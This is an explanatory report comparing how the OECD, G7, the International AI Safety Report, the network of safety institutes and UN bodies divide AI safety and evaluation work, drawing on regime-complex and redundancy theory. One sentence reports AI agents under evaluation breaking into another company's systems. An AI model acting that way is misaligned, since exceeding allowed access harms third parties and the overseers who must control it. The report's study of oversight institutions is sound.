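# How national AI safety institutes share work with the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

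## The international bodies and what each was set up to do

Several international bodies now deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles on AI in 2019. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. A summit at Bletchley Park in England that year led to an international scientific report on AI safety. Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union (EU) formed a network in 2024. In 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance.

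Nobody designed these bodies as a system. The same governments belong to most of them, their subjects overlap, and no treaty ranks one above another. They may be dividing the work sensibly, or several groups of officials may be doing the same job. Telling which requires knowing who belongs to each body, what it is allowed to do, and who does the work and pays for it.

### Frontier models, safety institutes and evaluations

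Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer scientific questions, among other things, so nobody can list its uses or misuses in advance. Governments that don't want to rely only on the developer's view of such a model have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their names differ and keep changing. The British one opened as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Canada still has an AI Safety Institute, and France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

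An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator decides what question the test should answer, picks or builds a set of tasks, runs the model on them under recorded settings, and scores the results. Two competent testers can make different choices at any of these steps and get different scores. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly; evaluators call drawing out a model's real ability "elicitation". AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* separates tests of a model's best possible performance from tests of how it performs in expected everyday use. A model could look dangerous on the first kind of test and harmless on the second, so a government comparing its results with another country's needs to know which kind the other country ran.

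Institutes also cooperate in pairs. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the UK and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and capabilities and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Agreements like this one are made outside all the bodies described below.

### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

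The OECD has the longest record on AI. In May 2019 its members and six other countries adopted the OECD Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which combines principles for trustworthy AI with advice to governments. The members revised it in 2024. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment that is not legally binding.

The OECD's main advantage over later initiatives is its permanent secretariat. Member states fund it through yearly contributions that rise with the size of their economies, so the OECD can still be working on a task five years after starting it, which a summit cannot do. On AI, it runs a public observatory of national policies, convenes a working party of government delegates on AI governance, and collects reports of AI incidents, by which it means events in which an AI system caused harm.

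The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a body separate from the OECD, although the OECD hosted its secretariat from the start. Canada and France promoted the idea through the G7, and 14 countries and the EU launched the partnership in June 2020 to put government officials and outside experts to work on applied projects. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work under the GPAI name, the only case so far in which two international AI bodies with overlapping members and tasks have combined. GPAI had 44 member countries at that point, including non-members of the OECD such as India and Brazil. Expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo support its projects. GPAI can publish and advise but cannot bind its members.

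### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 leaders agreed to create the Hiroshima Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima (Nordot, 2024). That October, they issued its main product, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. The country holding the yearly presidency organises the meetings and largely sets the agenda, so a project meant to last longer than one presidency needs another organisation to run it. The OECD does this for the code of conduct. At their meeting in Montréal in December 2025, the G7 (2025) ministers welcomed the OECD as their "knowledge partner". The term is fairly accurate, since the OECD provides the staff for work on which the G7 makes the political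 decisions.

The clearest example is the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations state publicly how they apply the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 asked the OECD to identify "mechanisms to monitor the voluntary adoption of the Code". The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates* records that G7 leaders welcomed the work in June 2024, ministers thanked the companies in the pilot that October, the G7 settled the final text in December, and the framework opened on the OECD's website on 7 February 2025.

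Participation in the reporting framework has grown slowly. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, gives the ministry's figures of 19 organisations in the first batch of April 2025 and 31 under version 2.0 in October 2026. The OECD counts 25 reports for the whole first round, so the later increase is six. That increase may not mean that more frontier developers are reporting, because version 2.0 also invites organisations that only deploy or supply advanced AI.

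The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a Friends Group that is much larger than the G7 itself. Japan launched the group in May 2024 at an OECD ministerial meeting, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes it as "a voluntary framework of countries that support the spirit" of the process. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined within its first seven months. Membership rose from 66 countries and regional bodies in March 2026 to 70 (69 countries and the EU) by August. A parallel community of companies and organisations grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October.

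Supporting the spirit of the process takes little commitment, though, so attendance is probably a better measure of involvement than membership. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), 34 of the 66 members attended the meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, nine of them at ministerial level. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted, and the head of GPAI's Tokyo centre moderated a round table. The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary steps for members to take over the following year.

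The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier models. According to 春夏冬, the chair's statement raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate tracks on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but the ministers did not decide to create one. On technical matters, the statement pointed to existing work elsewhere, including the OECD's working party, the Reporting Framework and the network of safety institutes.

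### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report is a document supported by a small organisation. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, 30 nations agreed to develop a shared scientific account of frontier AI risks. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

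About 100 AI experts contributed to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first full edition of the report. An advisory panel supports the chair, with representatives from 30 countries and from the UN, the EU and the OECD, which each have AI bodies of their own. The report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist to reduce them. Its stated aim is "a shared international understanding of risks from advanced AI". It makes no policy recommendations and does not bind governments.

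An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, and the second came out in February 2026.

According to the UK government, neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the Safety Report. The procedure gives this claim some support, since the chair and the writers decided what to do with reviewers' comments. The report had broad international backing, but the UK commissioned it, picked the chair and housed the secretariat inside its own safety institute. Britain and the participating countries agreed that this arrangement would continue "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed".

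### The Network of safety institutes

The US AI Safety Institute convened the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The Network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. France takes part both directly and through the EU, while Germany and Italy, also G7 members, take part only through the EU. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs, nor do China and India.

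In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, which AISI describes as a role for 2026 that includes leading the drafting of best-practice documents. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the network's purpose as building "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI".

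So far the Network has mostly published guidance on evaluation methods. In February 2026 it released eight points on which members agree, such as stating an evaluation's purpose before running it and describing the method fully enough for others to repeat. In the same publication, it listed five open questions. Members had not agreed, for instance, on how to test a whole AI system (a model together with the tools and software around it) rather than the model alone, or on how much an evaluator should disclose when the details could help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability.

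The first full guidance document followed in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul. It is intended for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers choosing benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, repeated rounds of elicitation, and the logs an evaluator should keep. Individual institutes have meanwhile taken up three of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should share, and France's about what to test first when time and money are limited.

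None of this is binding. The Network's announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention no budget or staff for the Network itself. Employees of the member institutes do the work and are paid by their own governments, so the Network's capacity in a given year depends on what those governments let their institutes do. The governments also have their own reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents American participation as a way to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British announcement focuses mainly on public trust and adoption. The two governments can write a testing manual together without settling that difference, at least while the manual stays technical.

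The Network's membership did not change in late 2026. AISI listed the same ten members in July, and no eleventh has been reported since. The Network gained some political endorsement on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Four of the nine governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) belong to the Network. The United States did not sign. The declaration recognises that the Network can help make evaluation results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but gives it no money or new powers.

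### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up both UN bodies through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. This fulfilled a promise member states had made in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology agreed in September 2024. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) tasks it with issuing "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. Like the Safety Report, the Panel reviews other people's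 research, and the resolution gives it no mandate to test models.

The Panel has forty experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General draws up a list after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures current. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, is one of the present co-chairs.

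The Panel started work quickly. It held its first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and its members first met in person in Madrid in April. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* gave 1 July as the launch date for a preliminary report. The first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) still listed 40 members.

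The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of up to two days a year. The resolution describes it as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". All UN member states may attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its subjects extend well beyond safety to human rights, open-source software, the compatibility of national rules, and the gap in computing power and skills between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary of each session. The co-chairs of the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, came from Estonia and El Salvador, and the Panel's report was on the agenda.

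The resolution sets locations for only two Dialogues, Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs of the second are to hold negotiations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may decide during the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The mandate of Panel members who started in early 2026 could therefore change or lapse about halfway through their terms, which run into 2029.

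Funding is the weak point of both bodies. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", which means without a new budget. Staff come from existing UN offices, and a joint secretariat runs the Dialogue. The Assembly encouraged states, foundations and the private sector to contribute voluntarily to anything further, such as travel for delegates from developing countries, and required that these contributions be public. An AI company could therefore help fund a panel that assesses its products, though outsiders would be able to see that it had done so.

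Resolution 79/325 has legal force inside the UN, where it creates the Panel and the Dialogue and gives the Secretary-General instructions. It does not require states or companies to act on the Panel's findings or the Dialogue's discussions.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, is newer than these bodies and separate from them. Its 29 founding countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The older bodies compared as follows in early December 2026.

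| Body | Members | Task | Main product | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI work, with GPAI | OECD members and other GPAI countries; 44 at the 2024 merger | Set principles, gather policy evidence, support applied projects | Recommendation on AI; policy observatory; reports | None; political commitment by adhering states |
| Hiroshima Process | G7 and EU; a Friends Group of 69 countries and the EU | Guide the conduct of advanced AI developers | Code of conduct; Reporting Framework, run by the OECD | None; organisations choose whether to take part |
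| Safety Report | Expert writers; advisers from 30 countries, the UN, EU and OECD (2025 edition) | Review the science on general-purpose AI and its risks | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 | None; no policy recommendations |
| Network | Nine countries and the EU | Improve and align methods of evaluation | Consensus points; best-practice guidance | None |
| UN Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Yearly report; thematic briefs | None on states or companies |
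| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states and other participants | Discuss international cooperation on AI governance | Co-chairs' summary | None on states or companies |

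## How to tell duplication from specialization

Two international bodies overlap when they share members, subjects or tasks. Nearly every pair of the AI bodies meets this loose standard. Overlap is neither good nor bad in itself. A country needs both a health ministry and hospitals, for example, even though both deal with illness.

Two bodies duplicate each other when they do the same task on the same object for the same users, so that one could stop without loss. They specialize when they do different tasks and can use each other's results.

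Even when two bodies do the same job, closing one may do harm because each catches some of the other's mistakes. This redundancy is useful if catching those mistakes is worth more than the second body costs. From the outside it looks the same as duplication, so a list of mandates isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Regime complexes

Political scientists call a group of institutions like these a regime complex. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor defined the term as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of plant genes and found five clusters of international agreements, which different groups had negotiated in different places. No agreement outranked the others. A company that bred a new crop from a wild plant might be covered by one agreement that protected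 its rights as a breeder, another that set minimum standards for intellectual property, and a third that promoted sharing the profits.

Inside a country, a court or a legislature can usually decide which of two conflicting rules applies. Between countries, often nobody can, so one institution can undercut what another has decided. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, treat this lack of an agreed ranking as the key feature of a regime complex. They also explain that such complexes grow because governments often find it easier to add an institution than to change or close an old one. In 2002, for example, governments set up a Global Fund to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, although the World Health Organization had existed since 1948. AI bodies have accumulated in much the same way, and the one exception is the merger of GPAI and the OECD's AI work.

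The theory fits AI imperfectly. Alter and Raustiala write mainly about formal, legal institutions that claim authority over an issue. They distinguish these from networks of domestic regulators, who share information and good practice but rarely claim authority as a group. The Network of safety institutes belongs with the regulators' networks, though Alter and Raustiala accept that a network can be part of a regime complex. None of the main AI bodies can bind a company or a state to a safety rule, so they have few rules that could conflict. They are more likely to disagree about facts and advice, such as how dangerous a model is or what its developer should publish.

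Having several institutions can be an advantage. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) place regime complexes between a single institution with comprehensive rules and a scatter of institutions with weak links or none. The parts of a regime complex are connected but have no overall design. Keohane and Victor argue that on climate such an arrangement can do better than any single treaty that governments would realistically sign, because different groups of states can move at different speeds. They cite studies which concluded that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer, had affected warming gases much more than the Kyoto Protocol, which governments wrote to limit those gases.

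They don't think this happens automatically. A fragmented complex can also produce gridlock, or forum shopping, in which governments choose the body most likely to give them the result they want. Keohane and Victor therefore offer six criteria for judging a regime complex:

- coherence, meaning that its parts are compatible and reinforce one another
- accountability to governments and the public
- effectiveness
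- determinacy, meaning that its rules are clear
- sustainability, meaning that it can survive political shocks
- epistemic quality, which includes keeping its rules consistent with the science and being able to revise them

These criteria are sensible for judging a whole complex, but they don't measure whether two of its parts do the same job. A complex could score well on all six even if two of its secretariats were writing the same document.

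Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, described the governance of AI as a weak regime complex. They found some links between institutions, such as the Hiroshima Process drawing on work by the OECD and GPAI, but judged that the institutions mostly worked in silos. In their view, UN talks on autonomous weapons can proceed separately from technical standards for business risk management without much harm, but separate efforts to write authoritative AI principles had fragmented the field. In a stronger complex, institutions would align their targets, share more information, form partnerships and have some way of resolving conflicts. They preferred this to a new central agency, partly because AI changes too quickly for a fixed mandate.

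Their assessment predates the Network and the UN Panel. The links have multiplied since then. The OECD now runs the Reporting Framework for the G7, and the UN, the EU and the OECD all have representatives on the Safety Report's advisory panel. More links make a complex less siloed on paper, but whether the work is better divided has to be checked for each pair of institutions.

### Four questions about any two bodies

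The definitions translate into four questions:

1. Do the two bodies do the same task?
2. Do they do it on the same object?
3. Do the same users rely on the results?
4. Would stopping one of them leave a gap?

The answer to the first question depends heavily on how finely one describes a task. If the description is as broad as "helps to govern AI", every AI body duplicates the others, and if it is detailed enough, none do, because no two documents are alike. A workable rule is to treat two products as doing the same task if a user could replace one with the other. A government that wants to know whether a model can help somebody make a weapon could replace one competent test for this with another, but not with a set of principles.

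What the bodies produce is a better guide here than their mandates, which tend to be broad. When the Network began in 2024, its members agreed on four priorities, which NIST lists as safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting tests, and "advancing global inclusion and information sharing". The last of these could describe almost any international body, and the UN's Global Dialogue also exists partly to share best practices. But the Network has produced guidance on how to run and record an evaluation, while the Dialogue produces a discussion among governments and a summary by its co-chairs, so nobody could use one body's product in place of the other's.

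The object is whatever the task is performed on, such as a model, a company's safety practices, a body of research or a national policy. Two institutes that run the same kind of test on different models are dividing up the work rather than duplicating it. They also aren't duplicating work if they test the same model for different dangers, because those are different tasks on the same object.

Users are easy to overlook. Two documents with nearly the same content may serve different users, because a government may not trust the body that wrote one of them, or may have had no part in it. The AI principles that worried Roberts and colleagues are an example. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019, and all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Both texts advise governments on how AI should be developed and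 used. For France, which belongs to both organisations, they nearly duplicate each other. A country that has never adhered to the OECD's principles may have helped to adopt only the UNESCO text. The answer to the third question, and therefore the verdict on duplication, can differ from country to country.

The fourth question is who would do one body's work if it closed next month, with which staff, and whether its users would accept the replacement. The closure could leave a gap in coverage, where nobody does the task any more, or a gap in reliability, where somebody still does it but errors are more likely to get through. Officials looking for savings will tend to miss a gap in reliability because it is invisible until an error occurs.

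| Same task, object and users? | What happens if one body stops | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Users lose nothing of value | Duplication |
| Yes | More errors get through, at a cost greater than the saving | Useful redundancy |
| No | Other bodies lose results they can use | Specialization |
| No | No other body loses anything it could use | Separate work, which may still matter to its own users |

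The last row covers silos, where two bodies avoid duplicating each other's work but still fail to specialize because neither can use what the other produces.

### What shared membership shows

People who suspect duplication often start by comparing membership lists. Seven of the Network's nine member countries belong to the OECD: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. All of these except Australia and South Korea are also in the G7. Kenya and Singapore belong to neither organisation. Germany and Italy, the other two G7 countries, are represented in the Network only through the EU.

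The large overlap in membership doesn't show that the G7, the OECD and the Network do the same work. Alter and Raustiala point out that two institutions with identical member states can reach different decisions because their mandates differ. An institution staffed by economists and in regular contact with industry will probably interpret a rule differently from one with an environmental mandate and many civil society participants. Institutions with the same members can also take on different tasks. Five governments belong to all three bodies. Through the G7 they agreed a code of conduct, through the OECD they pay staff who collect companies' reports on it, and through the Network they write guidance on testing models.

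Shared membership does not show that anyone is coordinating, because the people who represent a government in one body may not know what their colleagues agreed in another. Raustiala and Victor observed that foreign ministries no longer dominate international diplomacy and that many domestic agencies, often with distinct agendas, now take part. In AI, a government may send test engineers to the Network, policy delegates to the OECD and ministers to the G7. Coordination is difficult even within the G7, whose digital ministers considered a high-level coordination group in October 2026. They would not need one if each government automatically coordinated its own work.

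Better evidence of coordination would be a document that uses another body's results, staff who work for both bodies, or a written agreement on who does what. The statement from that same G7 meeting is a modest example, since it referred to existing technical work at the OECD and the Network. Shared membership makes such links easier to form, but one probably can't infer more than that from it.

Separate membership doesn't rule out duplicated effort either. Roberts and colleagues noted that China was outside GPAI and that no Chinese company belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that large technology companies founded with researchers and civil society organisations. They saw signs of two separate ecosystems forming. Two such groups could do nearly identical work without sharing any members. By the four questions, this would not count as duplication while each side's users refused the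 other side's results, but distrust would still lead both sides to pay for much the same work.

### When two bodies doing one job are worth the cost

When two bodies have the same task, object and users, the obvious response is to close one. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) describes this as the dominant view in academic writing about the US government, which then ran 82 programmes to ensure teacher quality. Doran traced this accidental redundancy to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each of which gains from having its own programmes. Some of the AI bodies may have a similar origin, since summit hosts like to have something new to announce, but a body can be useful now whatever its origin.

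The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in 1969, in an article on redundancy, rationality and "the problem of duplication and overlap". He argued against the ideal of an administration without overlap, in which units fit together so precisely that each must work perfectly. Redundancy can instead make a reliable whole from unreliable parts. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". Each backup adds a fixed cost and cuts the chance that everything fails at once by a constant factor.

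Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safety institute tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and misses one in ten, or 100 out of 1,000. A second institute with the same miss rate then tests the same models for the same capabilities. If its errors are independent of the first institute's, it misses only one in ten of those 100, which leaves 10 undetected, or 1 percent of the total. A third such institute would reduce the number to one.

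Now suppose the errors are related because both institutes use some of the same test questions. When the first institute misses something, the second also misses it half the time, so the number undetected is 50 instead of 10. If the two use the same methods and miss the same things, the number could stay at 100, and the second institute's entire budget would have bought no additional detections.

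The case for a second institute also depends on what else the money could buy, which most arguments for redundancy leave out. Suppose the same sum, spent on better staff and computing for the first institute, would cut its misses from 100 to 40. A second institute is then the better purchase only if it would miss fewer than 40 of those 100. It would miss 10 if its errors were independent of the first institute's, and 50 if it shared half of the first institute's misses.

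Independence is the condition that fails most easily. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. A number too large for the software shut down the guidance computer, which passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so the same error shut it down milliseconds later. Different parts can also fail together when they face the same conditions. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which engineers had considered practically impossible.

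Safety institutes could share a blind spot if they use the same benchmarks, recruit from the same few companies, or depend on the same developer for access to a model and information about it. The Network's purpose makes this harder to avoid, because comparable results require similar methods, which tend to produce similar mistakes. If ten institutes adopt one benchmark that fails to detect a capability, their ten reassuring results provide little more evidence than one. The Network could ease the problem by standardising how its members record and report tests while encouraging them to write their own test questions.

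Protection against capture also depends on independence. A body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to assess. Roberts and colleagues saw this as a particular risk for a single powerful AI agency, because large technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it. If two bodies had different funders and different people making the appointments, a company would have to win over both. But if both rely on that company's goodwill to see its models, it can pressure both at once.

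Somebody must also compare the results and decide what to do when they differ. Suppose each of the two independent institutes wrongly raises the alarm about 5 percent of harmless models. If a government acts whenever either institute raises the alarm, it will act wrongly on nearly 10 percent of harmless models. If it acts only when both do, false alarms fall to 0.25 percent, but it will miss 19 percent of the real dangers, compared with 10 percent for one institute. With three institutes and a majority vote, both kinds of error fall, to 2.8 percent of dangers missed and 0.7 percent false alarms. Downer recounts that this was the mathematician John von Neumann's method in the 1950s for building dependable computers from undependable parts. It requires funding for three institutes and somebody to count the votes, and a regime complex has no obvious body to do the counting. The results also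 can't be compared if the institutes keep them secret from one another.

The backup also has to work. Downer cites a rudder control on the Boeing 737 whose reserve part was used so rarely that it could fail without anyone noticing. An institution with a mandate to test models but no recent experience of testing them has a similar weakness. People who know that somebody else is checking may also check less carefully themselves, and calculations based on fixed error rates leave out this effect.

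*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends duplicated effort more broadly. It compares AI governance to the internet, where information can take another route if one connection fails, and argues that parallel efforts serve as natural experiments, some of which succeed while others fail. The argument about experiments is stronger, because when nobody yet knows how best to test a whole AI system, it makes sense for several institutes to try different approaches. But somebody then has to compare the approaches and drop the bad ones. The internet analogy is less convincing, because a rerouted message arrives unchanged, while a government that takes its problem to a different international body may get a different answer.

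Full specialization also carries a risk. If one body tests models, another reviews the science and a third hosts the negotiations, and each depends on the one before it, a failure by any of them makes the whole process fail. If each does its part properly 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, all three will succeed only 73 percent of the time.

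## Scientific assessment, technical testing and political negotiation as separate tasks

The usual defence of having so many AI bodies is that they do different jobs. Safety institutes test models, scientists assess the research, and governments negotiate over what to do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the last two jobs in July 2026, saying that the UN Panel would supply the evidence and the Global Dialogue "must now give the world direction" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Joris de Mooij makes the same distinction in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), describing the Dialogue as a political track and the Panel as a "scientific backbone".

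The argument behind this layered model has four premises:

1. Testing models, assessing the science and negotiating policy are separable tasks.
2. Each body is better placed for one of these tasks than the others are.
3. Results pass from testers to assessors, and from assessors to negotiators.
4. Keeping the tasks apart protects the science from politics.

If all four are true, the bodies specialize and the crowding is mostly harmless. If the third is false, the bodies work in isolation from one another, however good their work is. If the fourth is false, the science may still reach the negotiators, but they will have less reason to believe it.

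The UN's version of this division of tasks leaves out testing. Guterres named "policy, science and capacity" as the three pillars when he launched the Dialogue in September 2025. Governments that test frontier AI models do so mainly through their own safety institutes, outside the UN.

### The Network's testing guidance

Technical testing and scientific assessment appear to be separate tasks, since putting thousands of questions to a model is different work from reviewing published research. They are harder to separate when someone has to decide how to test a model, because that decision depends on how the results will be used.

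The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July. The guidance advises testers to settle the purpose of an evaluation first, then define the exact ability to measure, and then check whether the chosen test measures it. For software that screens job applicants, one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones. That choice belongs to the employer, and the tester needs to score the software differently for each. With a frontier model, the equivalent choice is between missing a dangerous capability and raising a false alarm. It arguably belongs to a government, but the tester will make it if no government does.

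*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, deals mostly with technical testing. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers, and assumes that testers will choose from existing tests. Its listed exclusions include building new tests, interpreting results, attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, and testing AI agents. Leaving out interpretation fits the layered model, in which the Network measures and somebody else decides what the score means. The guidance also sets no pass mark for models.

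The Network's testing guidance comes close to setting a standard. It advises testers to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Standards bodies write rules of this kind. A ministry buying an AI system could require its testers to follow the guidance, making it a standard in practice even if no state had adopted it as one. AISI expects the Network's work to need continued coordination with standards bodies.

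Much of the guidance's content is American. Its three design principles (comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled costs) all draw on a NIST document that the US institute had released as a draft for public comment. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the Network's early consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. The guidance may draw on the American draft simply because it was the best one available. But a country outside the Network that adopts the guidance had no vote on the method, and at least one government with a vote was openly pursuing its national interest.

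The guidance is less useful to the scientists because it leaves out agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The UN Panel devoted its first thematic brief to an incident involving agents. Many of the practices also apply to agents, but the Network refers testers elsewhere for problems specific to agents, such as how to build a secure test environment. According to AISI, the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

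### Bodies that do more than one task

The safety institutes, the UN Panel and the Dialogue could not easily do one another's jobs. The institutes have the engineers, the Panel has experts from every region, and the Dialogue has a seat for every UN member state.

Other bodies don't fit into a single layer. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, sets international technical standards and has 194 member states. One of its standards groups, Study Group 21, works on AI benchmarks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8 July workshop at AI for Good, the ITU's annual summit, built on that work. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool the evaluation capabilities of organisations around the world.

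The ITU also does political work. With UNESCO, it coordinated the secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue, which closed the day before the workshop. In July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the UN dialogue, the ITU held its own "AI Governance Dialogue". The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports participants from around 170 countries, about as many as registered for the UN's meeting a year later.

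If the ITU's Study Group 21 produces sets of test questions, testers could run them using the Network's method, and the two bodies would be specializing. If it instead writes rules on how to run and score an evaluation, the ITU would duplicate the Network's work. The users would still be partly different, because China and India belong to the ITU but are not members of the Network.

The OECD is even harder to assign to a single layer. Its written submission to the Dialogue (OECD, 2026) offered definitions of an AI system and an AI incident, a database of more than 2,200 policy initiatives, its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and the Reporting Framework. These belong to all three layers or to none. The OECD argued that the Dialogue should avoid duplicating existing efforts and that its value lies in "broadening existing policy deliberations to a wider global audience".

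The OECD's advice against a separate UN definition of an AI system is sensible, because many national laws already reflect the OECD's definition and a rival one would create a lot of work for little benefit. The OECD also has an interest in giving this advice, since its definitions would become the global ones, although most governments had no part in writing them. So the bodies may agree that they should divide the work and still compete over who does which part.

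### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The third premise was first seriously tested in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, when the UN Panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue.

Six months of consultations preceded the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the most. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning gaining the skills, computing power and institutions needed to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

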